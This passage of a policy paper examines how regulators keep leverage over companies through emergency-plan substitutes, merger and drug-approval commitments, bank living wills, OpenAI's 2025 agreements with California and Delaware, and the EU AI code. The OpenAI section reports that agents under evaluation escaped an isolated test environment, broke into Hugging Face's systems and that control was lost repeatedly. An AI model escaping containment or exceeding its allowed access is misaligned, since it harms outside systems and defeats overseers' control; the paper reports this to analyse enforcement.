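None of the challengers seriously disputed that officials would try to help, but it was harder to say how well an unrehearsed response would work. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the rule assumed local governments had the resources to carry out the utility's plan, but the court found no such assumption in it. FEMA told the NRC that it was reluctant to judge a plan without state and local participation, because it would have to rely too much on conjecture. Three Mile Island gives the critics some support, since officials there tried to protect the public and the result was confusion.

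The NRC admitted that a utility's plan was unlikely to protect people as well as one with full government participation, but said the plan could still be adequate, which had also been Congress's view in 1980. A plant without an adequate plan would still get no license, and the NRC promised to take FEMA's uncertainty into account in each case. It added that its rules had always treated emergency plans differently from safety equipment. A reactor with a deficient plan could ordinarily run for at least four months while the utility corrected the plan, but a major fault in the emergency cooling system would justify an immediate shutdown.

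This reply is weakest on what "adequate" means. In its 1986 Shoreham decision, the NRC had said it might look favorably on a utility plan that cut radiation doses about as much as a plan with government cooperation would. In the 1987 rule, it disclaimed any such comparison and set no minimum dose reduction or evacuation time, explaining that it had never judged emergency plans by such numbers. That is a fair answer to the charge that it had lowered a standard, but it also means the licensing process was not designed to measure how much protection the public lost when a government refused to take part.

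President Reagan tried to strengthen the substitute with Executive Order 12657, signed on November 18, 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988). Under the order, a utility can ask FEMA for help by certifying that state or local governments have failed to plan adequately. FEMA must supply federal resources as a last resort and evaluate the resulting plan as though a state had submitted it. These duties gave FEMA less room to hold back, as it had earlier. If no competent local authority is available in an accident, FEMA must take command or delegate the job to another federal agency. The order also tells FEMA to seek repayment from the utility and, as far as the law allows, from the governments that refused to plan, which had previously faced little direct cost for refusing.

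FEMA probably could not lawfully have taken command. The Congressional Research Service (1989) examined the two most likely sources of authority in its memo *Whether the Federal Emergency Management Agency May Assume "Command and Control Functions"*. It concluded that the civil defense law let FEMA guide and coordinate local officials but probably gave it no police powers. The disaster relief law provided only for assistance, which a governor had to request first. FEMA's acting general counsel had reached the same conclusion about the civil defense law in 1985. FEMA's regulations on this kind of federal help, *44 CFR Part 352*, were still in force in August 2026.

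### Shoreham closes and Seabrook opens

LILCO eventually won its license. In September 1988 a licensing board approved full-power operation, accepting the argument that officials would cooperate in a real accident, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel OKs License for N.Y. Nuclear Plant*. The full commission approved the license in April 1989.

By then LILCO had agreed to give the plant up. Under a deal reached in May 1988, New York would buy it for $1 and let LILCO raise its rates by 5 percent a year for at least three years and perhaps seven more, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Ten such increases would raise rates by 63 percent. On February 28, 1989, the two sides signed an agreement to close the plant (Westfair Online). LILCO still had a use for the license because the deal depended on a vote, which was expected by mid-June according to another Los Angeles Times report,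 *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. The deal went through, and the state dismantled the 809-megawatt reactor.

Refusing to plan had helped New York keep Shoreham closed for years without having to buy it. The 1987 rule seems to have changed that, because the NRC could now license the plant anyway. The Los Angeles Times noted in *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* that the state's efforts to close Shoreham sped up after the rule. New York also controlled electricity rates, and LILCO had spent more than $5 billion on a plant that produced nothing to sell, so the state could offer rate increases in return for closure. The rule's effect is hard to separate from that of LILCO's need for money, which would have made a deal attractive in any case.

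New Hampshire, Seabrook's host state, supported the utility and took part in emergency planning, but the ten-mile zone extended into Massachusetts, which refused to participate. Commenters had warned the NRC about this kind of conflict in 1980. Neighboring communities have to plan for an accident but get no share of the taxes a plant pays where it is located. The utility wrote a plan for the Massachusetts towns, and the NRC licensed Seabrook for full power in 1990. The D.C. Circuit upheld that license in *Massachusetts v. NRC* (1991), although it found that the NRC had not adequately explained its rejection of one challenge to an earlier low-power license.

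Massachusetts did not set the rates of Seabrook's lead owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, so it could not offer the kind of bargain that closed Shoreham. It could still help prolong the case, and delay was expensive for a company with so much money invested in one plant. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 1988, more than two years before Seabrook got its full-power license.

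### What a substitute does to a veto

A license condition that needs a third party's cooperation hands that party a veto, unless the regulator will accept a substitute. The value of the veto depends on how good the substitute is. Let V be what the license is worth to the applicant, q the chance that the regulator will accept the substitute, and k the cost of pursuing it, including delay. Without the third party's help, the applicant can expect qV − k. The most it will pay for that help is therefore

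V − (qV − k) = (1 − q)V + k.

Suppose a license is worth $2 billion. If the applicant has no substitute for the third party's cooperation, the third party can demand up to the full $2 billion. If a substitute would cost $300 million to pursue and have a 70 percent chance of securing the license, its expected value is $1.1 billion (70 percent of $2 billion, minus $300 million), so the applicant will pay the third party at most $900 million.

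Suffolk County wanted the plant closed, not a payment. With a substitute available, the applicant in the example loses an expected $1.1 billion if it gives up its project, so an opponent like the county would have to offer at least that much to persuade it to do so. Something like this happened in New York, where the public first kept the plant closed by refusing to plan and later paid for its closure through electricity bills.

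If a regulator approves a utility's own plan too easily, the utility has little reason to accommodate the county. The NRC guards against this by requiring a good-faith effort, and it expected the difficulty of getting a utility-only plan approved to push utilities toward cooperation. But that difficulty also lets opponents impose years of costs on utilities. The NRC also conceded that a county's refusal to participate could still block a plant if the utility's plan was inadequate.

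Unlike EPA's federal plans for power plants, the NRC's substitute relied on the police and other officials who had refused to plan. The substitute could remove their veto over the license, but an evacuation would still depend on them. Any license that relies on third parties, including one for frontier AI, could have this weakness.

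## Commitments given to win approval: Comcast, new drugs and OpenAI

The NRC wanted an adequate emergency plan in place before it let a reactor run at full power. Many regulators instead approve first and accept a promise about what the applicant will do later. Such a promise can cover things the regulator has no power to order, but the regulator loses much of its leverage once it grants approval. Comcast, drug companies and OpenAI all made such promises. The benefit to the public has depended largely on who could enforce them afterwards.

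### Comcast accepts a rule it had beaten in court

In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered Comcast, the largest US cable company, to stop interfering with its customers' file sharing. Comcast sued, and in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010) the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC had not shown it had authority to give the order. That December the FCC tried again with a general rule on net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block or discriminate against lawful traffic. The legal basis of the new rule was also doubtful.

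At the time, Comcast also needed the FCC's approval for a deal it had made to buy control of NBCUniversal, which owned the NBC network and local television stations. A broadcast license cannot change hands unless the FCC finds that the transfer serves the public interest. If the FCC can't make that finding, it sends the deal to a hearing, and the delay alone can end a merger.

The FCC approved the purchase in January 2011. In return, Comcast agreed to obey the net neutrality rule for seven years, even if a court struck it down. In January 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule's main parts in *Verizon v. FCC*. The FCC's replacement rule took effect in June 2015, so for about 17 months Comcast was barred from blocking or slowing traffic while most of its competitors, including Verizon, were not. Comcast even advertised its commitment while seeking approval to merge with Time Warner Cable,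 a deal it later abandoned.

Several parties could hold Comcast to its promises. The FCC could fine it for breaking a condition of the approval. The Justice Department, which had reviewed the deal under antitrust law, obtained a separate court decree that barred Comcast from discriminating against the traffic of rival online video services. Breaching that decree would have been contempt of court. Rivals that wanted NBCUniversal's programs could take Comcast to arbitration without waiting for an agency to act.

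The FCC did enforce some of the terms. Comcast had promised to sell internet service without a television package for $49.95 a month. After the FCC investigated whether it was marketing the plan properly, Comcast paid $800,000 in 2012 and extended the offer by a year. The financial channel Bloomberg complained that Comcast was breaking another condition by not placing it next to other news channels. The FCC agreed, but its final decision came more than two years after the complaint, a long delay for conditions that lasted only seven years.

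An applicant has little chance to challenge a condition after accepting it. Under FCC rules, a company that dislikes the terms of an approval must reject the whole approval within 30 days and ask for a hearing. Customers may have a better chance. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. FCC* (2020), the D.C. Circuit let several customers of Charter, another cable company, challenge conditions that Charter had accepted in a 2016 merger. The customers argued that the conditions had raised their bills. The court struck down two of the conditions, one of which required discounted service for poor households, after the FCC declined to defend their legality. A later commission can therefore let a condition be struck down by declining to defend it in court.

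Comcast's net neutrality duty expired in January 2018, a month after the FCC voted to repeal the general rule. The duty had filled the gap left by the 2014 ruling, but because it had a fixed end date, neither it nor the general rule was in force once the repeal took effect that June.

### The same power under a different commission

The "public interest" standard does not specify a policy, so each commission can use it to pursue its own. While the NBCUniversal deal was pending, Comcast signed agreements with civil rights groups promising more diversity in its business. In March 2025 the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, said companies that wanted merger approvals should get busy ending diversity programs that he considered discriminatory.

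Verizon told the FCC in May 2025 that it was ending its diversity programs, and the FCC approved its $20 billion purchase of the internet provider Frontier the next day. T-Mobile made a similar promise in July, the same week the FCC approved its purchase of most of the mobile carrier UScellular. The FCC got both promises without having to write a rule, take public comments on it and defend it in court.

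The media company Skydance went further to win approval of its $8 billion merger with Paramount, the owner of CBS. It promised to have no diversity programs and to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias in CBS's news. The FCC approved the deal by two votes to one in July 2025. The Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor broadcasters, so an order to submit news coverage to a bias review would have been very hard to defend. (The section on informal threats explains the First Amendment test for pressure of this kind.)

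These promises are also harder for outsiders to enforce than Comcast's were. The ombudsman reports to Paramount's management, and neither viewers nor competitors got a right to arbitration. A future commission could ignore the promises or demand the opposite in the next merger. The companies may keep their promises anyway, because they expect to need the FCC's approval again. T-Mobile, for instance, regularly buys spectrum licenses from other carriers, and the FCC must approve each transfer.

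Comcast's net neutrality duty was clearly connected to its merger, because a company that owns both the wires and the shows has a reason to slow down rivals' shows. Verizon's hiring policies were less clearly connected to its purchase of a fiber network. The law limits conditions unrelated to the permit, as the section on license design explains, but a company that wants its deal to close has little reason to invoke those limits.

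### Drug studies that companies never began

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market until the company shows that it is safe and effective. Some risks are too rare to appear in the trials before approval. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, trials with 3,000 patients have only about a 26 percent chance of including even one case. The FDA therefore often wanted further studies after a drug went on sale.

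Before 2007, the FDA could require studies after a drug's approval only in a few situations, such as for drugs it had approved on early evidence and for some drugs used by children. In other cases, it asked the company to commit to a study while the application was pending. Companies usually agreed, since each month of delay could cost them a month of sales. If a company then didn't do the study, the FDA's main sanction was to withdraw the drug. It generally needed evidence that the drug was unsafe or ineffective to do so, and the missing study might have been the only way to get that evidence.

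In September 2005 the FDA listed 1,231 open study commitments for drugs, and companies had not begun 797 of them, or 65 percent. A year later they had not begun 899 of 1,259, or 71 percent. These figures overstate how often companies broke their word, because they leave out finished studies and include some that were not yet due to start. The FDA classed only a small share as delayed, but it counted a study as delayed only if it had fallen behind its own schedule, so a generous schedule could hide a long wait. The health department's inspector general also found in 2006 that about a third of the progress reports companies owed were missing or incomplete, so the FDA could not always tell how the studies were progressing.

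In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because of heart attacks and strokes, Congress gave the FDA the power to order a study of a serious safety risk, either at approval or later if new evidence appears. The agency must first find that reports of side effects and its own monitoring of health data would not be enough. The company must follow a timetable for the study. If it fails to do so without good cause, it may not sell the drug and faces fines of $250,000 for a first violation, rising with continued delay to at most $10 million in one proceeding.

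This direct mandate removed the need to bargain over safety studies. The FDA still relies on voluntary commitments for many other studies, such as tests of how well a drug works at a different dose. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies*, by Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), followed 614 required and voluntary studies from 2009 and 2010. By late 2015 companies had finished just over half and had not started about a fifth. That seems much better than before, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the older counts were snapshots of unfinished work and the newer one followed a group of studies over time.

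Companies did not finish every study on time, even when the FDA had the legal power to require it. The FDA approves some drugs on early evidence. For example, it approves some cancer drugs because they shrink tumors, on condition that the company later proves they help patients live longer or better. The FDA could require these trials long before 2007. But in 2022 the inspector general reported that trials were incomplete for 104 of the 278 applications approved on early evidence, and that 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date.

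Approval makes a follow-up trial harder to run, because once patients can get a drug from their doctor, few want to join a study in which they might receive a placebo. Withdrawing a drug is also slow and unpopular. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed its follow-up trial in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023.

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a drug's follow-up trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. If it does, the company has to start recruiting patients while it still needs the FDA's consent. The same law let the FDA withdraw approval more quickly and required companies to report on the trial's progress every six months.

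### How two states gained a say over OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. It later created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, and in 2024 it wanted to restructure to raise more money. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told Route Fifty that the nonprofit form had made it hard to raise capital and pay employees in shares (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

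OpenAI did not need a state license for its models. But a nonprofit must use its assets for its stated purpose, and because it has no shareholders to sue managers who spend the money on something else, state attorneys general enforce this duty. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets or do business in that state, including those incorporated elsewhere.

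OpenAI did not need a permit from either office, but it needed both not to sue. Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that officials in both states could go to court if they objected to the plan. A lawsuit might have failed, but investors wanted certainty. SoftBank, the largest investor in OpenAI's 2025 funding round, could cut its investment by billions of dollars if the company did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. That deadline made delay costly, much as a merger agreement does.

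Delaware opened its review in October 2024. California asked OpenAI for information about its plan, its assets and any asset transfers, according to The Markup (2025). OpenAI had first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from both states, it agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public purpose alongside profit.

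In September 2025, after several young people who had used ChatGPT died, the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI's board to improve safety. They argued that OpenAI's charitable mission already required safe deployment and promised to enforce that mission, as MLex reported in *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). This let them use their power over charitable money to press for AI safety. The argument worked because OpenAI had written the safe development of AI into its purpose, and they could not have used it against a developer that had started as an ordinary company.

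### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI and California signed their agreement on October 27, 2025. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these main terms on safety and control, and Delaware announced largely the same ones the next day:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Control of the company | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of shares |
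| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders |
| Safety committee | The committee belongs to the nonprofit, oversees model development and deployment, and has an approval right over the company's actions on safety |
| Power to halt | The committee can require precautions, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow |
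| Independence | The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, and within a year one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board |
| Information | The company publishes a yearly report on its mission, and its senior staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter |
| Advance notice | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a loss of its appointment rights or a move out of California |

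Some of the other terms had little to do with safety. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, which Attorney General Rob Bonta listed among the concessions in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He told Fortune (2025) that in return his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

The memorandum states that the committee already had the power to halt releases, under a board resolution of September 2024. The two states prevented OpenAI from quietly weakening the committee during the restructuring, and they obtained a promise of notice before any material change to its authority. This has some value, but less than creating a new safeguard would. The states also left the committee to judge whether a model is safe enough, rather than setting a safety standard of their own.

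Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocacy groups that had opposed the restructuring, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the result was a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. Bartlett expected the safety committee to have a "pretty active role".

California can take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the agreement sets no penalties, so if OpenAI broke a term, the state would have to ask a judge to order compliance and might have to show what a phrase such as "safety and security" covers. The 21-day notice gives the attorney general time to prepare a lawsuit but no veto. The nonprofit's board may also give up its special shares, which would end its control of the company.

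### The first year

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the committee had formally asked for delays of models twice, and that requests for more information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and adds that Kolter reported no resistance from the company, but it does not give the dates of the delays. Since the committee had the same power before the restructuring, it is hard to credit the delays to the agreement.

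A harder test of OpenAI's commitments came in July 2026, when AI agents that the company was evaluating escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. After the agents crashed a server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluation three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the safety committee heard about these warnings before the attack.

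The agreement fits this incident poorly. The strongest power it spells out is to halt a release, but the agents did their damage before any release. The committee's authority over "model development" may well cover testing, but the committee can't review a danger it doesn't know about. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The agreement obliges the company to provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement between them. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be demanding those resources from a board they belong to.

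In September the coalition assessed 20 terms. It rated five as met. For eight more, it saw no sign of a breach but could not check, so it presumed that OpenAI was meeting them. It considered three possibly broken, including the duty to put the mission first in safety decisions. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, although California was entitled to a copy.

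The agreement did lead to one visible change. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as its second director with no seat on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, calls this the bare minimum, because nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. But OpenAI had little room to argue about what it owed, because the agreement specified the number of directors and the deadline. The agreement's vaguer terms have been harder to assess.

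The states used their general powers to respond to the Hugging Face attack. California opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*), which it still needed despite the quarterly meetings and the promise of "timely information". Delaware also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced that it had done the same, although Alabama had no agreement with OpenAI.

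California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered subpoenas mostly with public material. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that the company said it has been open about the incident.

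The state brought the case under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. It wants civil penalties, OpenAI's profits from the practices the state considers risky, and an order to change the company's practices. The 2025 agreement includes no penalties, which may be one reason the state used other laws. The agreement did not prevent the suit because California had reserved all its rights when it signed.

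The attorneys general are also elected, so a company or its allies can try to influence who enforces the terms. In 2026, a new political group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in the Democratic primary for Delaware attorney general (Baker 2026, *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*).

### Why leverage falls after approval

The inequality from the first section, c ≤ p × L, applies to such promises both before and after approval. While the application is pending, L is the value of the approval and p is close to 1. After approval, L is the penalty for breaking the promise and p is the chance that the regulator will impose it. An applicant can therefore make a promise that later costs less to break than to keep.

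Suppose a drug approval is worth $1 billion and the FDA wants a follow-up study that costs $40 million. The company will gladly promise the study to win approval. Once the drug is on sale, a 20 percent chance of a $10 million fine costs the company only $2 million on average, which gives it little reason to do the study. The FDA could threaten to withdraw the drug, but patients and doctors may now depend on it. If the company puts the chance of withdrawal at 1 percent, the threat adds $10 million to its expected loss, and the total is still well below the cost of the study.

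The safest remedy is to require the measure before the approval, as the NRC did with emergency plans and as Congress later allowed for follow-up trials. That is impossible for duties that last for years, such as net neutrality, but the regulator can hold back part of the benefit. If the drug's approval lapsed after three years unless the company delivered the study, and an extension was worth $300 million, even a 50 percent chance of losing the extension would outweigh the cost of the study. Automatic expiry also makes the threat more credible, as the automatic deadlines in the Clean Air Act do.

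When the approval has to be permanent, the wording of the commitments matters more. Comcast's net neutrality promise survived the 2014 ruling because the FCC had worded it to apply even if a court struck down the net neutrality rule. Comcast's promises to competitors had some effect because the competitors could enforce them. A similar agreement with an AI developer could require it to publish the safety committee's decisions, report incidents within a fixed number of days and pay a stated sum for each breach. The regulator could also require a deposit and keep it after a breach, so that the developer would have to go to court to get it back.

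Applicants have good reasons to resist some of these terms. An approval that may lapse is worth less to investors, and the regulator can use each renewal to make new demands. If the FCC had approved a merger for only three years, it could have demanded diversity programs at one review and their abolition at the next. A renewal clause is harder to abuse in this way if it limits the review to whether the company kept its original promises.

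## Company-written plans with an official fallback: bank living wills and the EU AI code

A regulator loses much of its leverage once it grants an approval. A regulator that supervises the same companies for years can ask them for a plan, reject it if it is inadequate, and impose harsher terms until they fix it. US bank regulators treat the largest banks this way, and the European Union has a related system for AI developers. Both resemble the Clean Air Act's federal plan, except that companies write the plans instead of states.

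### A bank plans its own bankruptcy

The investment bank Lehman Brothers had no plan for bankruptcy when it collapsed in 2008, and the disorder reportedly made the financial crisis worse, according to GAO's *Resolution Plans* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office. The government then put hundreds of billions of dollars into other large banks. To avoid doing so again, Congress passed section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, which requires each large bank to file a "living will" explaining how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without a bailout or a wider panic. The requirement first applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion in 2018.

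Filing the plan is a direct mandate. But section 165(d) does not tell a bank to close subsidiaries or keep more cash in its London office. Regulators obtain changes like these through their power to reject the plan. The procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, has four steps:

1. The bank files its plan with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.
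2. If both agencies find that the plan is "not credible" or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy, they tell the bank what is wrong and set a deadline. The bank must send a revised plan, including any changes it proposes to its business or structure.
3. If the bank doesn't fix the plan, the agencies may jointly make it hold more capital or cash, or restrict its growth and activities, until it does.
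4. If the plan is still deficient two years after those restrictions began, the agencies may order the bank to sell parts of its business.

The agencies' own regulation, *Failure to cure deficiencies on resubmission of a resolution plan* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires them to find that the sale is necessary for an orderly bankruptcy.

Unlike EPA, which can write an air plan for a state, the bank regulators do not write a living will for a bank. Their penalties partly make up for a bad plan. Requiring more capital makes the bank less likely to fail, limiting its growth stops it from becoming harder to wind down, and a forced sale makes it smaller. If a bank failed and bankruptcy looked unworkable, another part of the Act would let the FDIC take control of it.

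The gradual steps make the threat more credible. Suppose fixing its plan would cost a bank $200 million. A forced sale would cost $5 billion, but if the bank sees only a 1 percent chance of that, the expected cost is $50 million, which is less than the cost of fixing the plan. A ban on acquisitions would cost $300 million, and if the bank thinks a ban is 80 percent likely, the expected cost is $240 million, which is enough to make it fix the plan.

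### Five banks fail in 2016

The agencies did not jointly reject any plan in the first three rounds, from 2012 to 2014. In April 2016 they jointly rejected the plans of five of the country's eight largest banks. The Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* lists the problems:

| Bank | Who rejected the plan | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Both agencies | Cash for its subsidiaries; when to file for bankruptcy |
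| Bank of New York Mellon | Both agencies | Shared services; legal structure; doubtful assumptions about a temporary bank |
| JPMorgan Chase | Both agencies | Cash for its subsidiaries; legal structure; winding down derivatives; when to file for bankruptcy |
| State Street | Both agencies | Shared services; legal structure; capital; cash for its subsidiaries |
| Wells Fargo | Both agencies | Errors in the plan; shared services; legal structure |
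| Goldman Sachs | FDIC only | Derivatives; estimates of the cash it would need |
| Morgan Stanley | Federal Reserve only | Cash for its subsidiaries |
| Citigroup | Neither | Lesser weaknesses |

Most of these problems follow from how the banks planned to fail. Six of the eight proposed that only the parent company would go bankrupt, while its subsidiaries kept operating or were sold. For that to work, each subsidiary needs enough cash to keep operating, and the parent has to file for bankruptcy before the money runs out. Shared services are a problem because a subsidiary that runs the payroll or computer systems for the whole group might be sold.

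The agencies required the banks to fix specific problems in their plans by October 1, 2016. JPMorgan had to estimate how much cash each important subsidiary would need after a bankruptcy filing and name possible buyers for the businesses it proposed to sell. State Street had to identify every critical service and show which parts of the group depended on it. Wells Fargo had to introduce quality control because its plan contained material errors.

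Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley avoided that deadline because only one agency had rejected each bank's plan. Under the law, rejection by one agency has no immediate consequence, so the two banks had until July 2017 to address the problems in their plans. The more lenient agency in effect decides whether a bank faces penalties.

Four of the five banks met the October deadline to the agencies' satisfaction. Wells Fargo fixed its quality control but not its shared services or legal structure. According to American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test*, the agencies complained that much of the bank's approach to simplifying that structure amounted to a few sentences of aspirations.

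On December 13, 2016, the agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up international banking entities or acquiring any nonbank subsidiary. They also warned that if a new plan due by March 31 failed too, they would freeze the size of the bank's nonbank and brokerage businesses at their September 2016 level (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016).

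Wells Fargo filed an adequate plan in March, and the agencies lifted the restrictions on April 24, 2017, as recorded in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017). The restrictions had lasted just over four months. They were probably cheap for the bank, since it could still expand its main business at home, and the freeze on its brokerage would have hurt more. (The better-known cap on Wells Fargo's total assets, which the Federal Reserve imposed in 2018 after the bank's fake-accounts scandal, came from a different power.)

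### Did the banks become simpler?

Early evidence suggests that living wills had not made the banks simpler. *What Can We Learn from Publicly Available Data in Banks' Living Wills?* (Bright, Glasserman and colleagues, 2016) compared the public parts of the plans that the eight banks filed in 2014 and 2015. None of the banks had reduced its number of critical operations, and half had not changed their number of important legal entities. In October 2015 the eight banks together had 13,682 legal entities, some of them 20 layers below the parent.

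Those figures predate the 2016 rejections, so they can't show what the rejections achieved. The number of entities also seems a poor guide to what the regulators cared about. Both agencies rejected the plans of State Street and Bank of New York Mellon, which had the fewest entities (213 and 825), but they did not jointly reject those of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had more than 3,000 each.

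Evidence from a longer period is more favorable to living wills. Goldberg and Meehl (2020) found in *Complexity in Large U.S. Banks* that the average number of legal entities in large US banks fell between 2007 and 2017. But the range of industries the banks operated in shifted more than it shrank, and the banks remained very complex. The decline began before living wills had much effect, and banks had other reasons to close subsidiaries after the crisis, so it is hard to say how much the plans contributed.

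The banks did prepare better for failure. In its 2017 plan, JPMorgan Chase reported that since 2015 it had placed money in its subsidiaries in advance and created a holding company with no outside debt, with a binding agreement to support the important parts of the group. These measures answer the regulators' complaints fairly directly, but a bank can adopt all of them and still have thousands of legal entities.

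No large US bank has gone through bankruptcy using one of these plans, so it is unclear whether they would work. The companies and outside experts that GAO interviewed thought planning had made large firms easier to wind down, although the companies had an interest in saying so. Credit Suisse, which also filed US living wills, came close to failing in March 2023. Swiss authorities had prepared a plan to wind it down, but they chose to arrange a takeover by UBS, with public guarantees. Although this was a Swiss decision under Swiss law, it suggests that governments may hesitate to use such a plan even when they have one.

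### A standard the banks could not see

Congress never explained what makes a plan credible, and for years neither did the agencies. GAO found in 2016 that they had not disclosed how they judged credibility. The agencies kept their feedback letters confidential until that April, when they began publishing them with limited redactions (*Fed, FDIC, and "Not Credible" Resolution Plans*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016).

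The schedule made this worse. Banks had to file a plan every year, but the agencies took nine months on average to review one, and a bank could need three months to get a new plan through its board. This left no time to act on the feedback. One regulator told GAO that banks should ideally have six months to do so. The agencies have since moved the largest banks to a two-year cycle.

Outsiders still know little about what the living wills contain. In 2015 the public part of a plan was between 30 and 102 pages long, and Bright and colleagues concluded that it was not enough to judge whether a bank could go through bankruptcy without government support. Citigroup, which operated in 100 jurisdictions, mentioned only two foreign supervisors in its public section. Some secrecy may be justified, since publishing a bank's exact weak points could frighten its lenders. The law also bars private lawsuits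 based on a living will, so nobody outside the government can enforce one, whereas Comcast's rivals could take its commitments to arbitration.

Secrecy makes the later results hard to interpret, because the banks may have improved or the regulators may have asked for less. The agencies found no deficiencies in the eight banks' 2017 plans, although Reg Report's *Four big banks' 'living wills' (out of eight) still need work* (2017) noted that four plans had lesser problems. In 2024 the agencies again found weaknesses in four plans. In May 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reported no problems in any of the eight.

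Some regulators now have doubts about the process. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and a member of the FDIC's board, abstained from the 2026 vote because he saw problems with the process, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026). In July 2026 the FDIC proposed to stop judging the credibility of a separate set of plans that insured banks file only with the FDIC, and to give up the enforcement powers attached to that judgment, according to KPMG (2026). The law firm Freshfields notes that the proposal would not change section 165(d), but a bank might reasonably conclude that the chance of a penalty under that section has fallen too.

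### The EU's law and its code

The EU's AI Act imposes direct requirements on companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Article 53 requires all of them to document the model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Open-source models have some exemptions.

Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting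 AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Article 56 leaves such details to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code with input from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

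The code's safety chapter is the most like a living will. A developer that signs it must write its own safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. It must also report incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer chooses the risk limits, much as a bank chooses its strategy for bankruptcy, and the AI Office judges the result.

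A developer can comply with the Act in more than one way:

| Situation | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| The developer signs the code | It can use the code to show that it complies, until an official European standard exists |
| The developer doesn't sign | It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying |
| There is no adequate code | The Commission may impose common rules on all developers |

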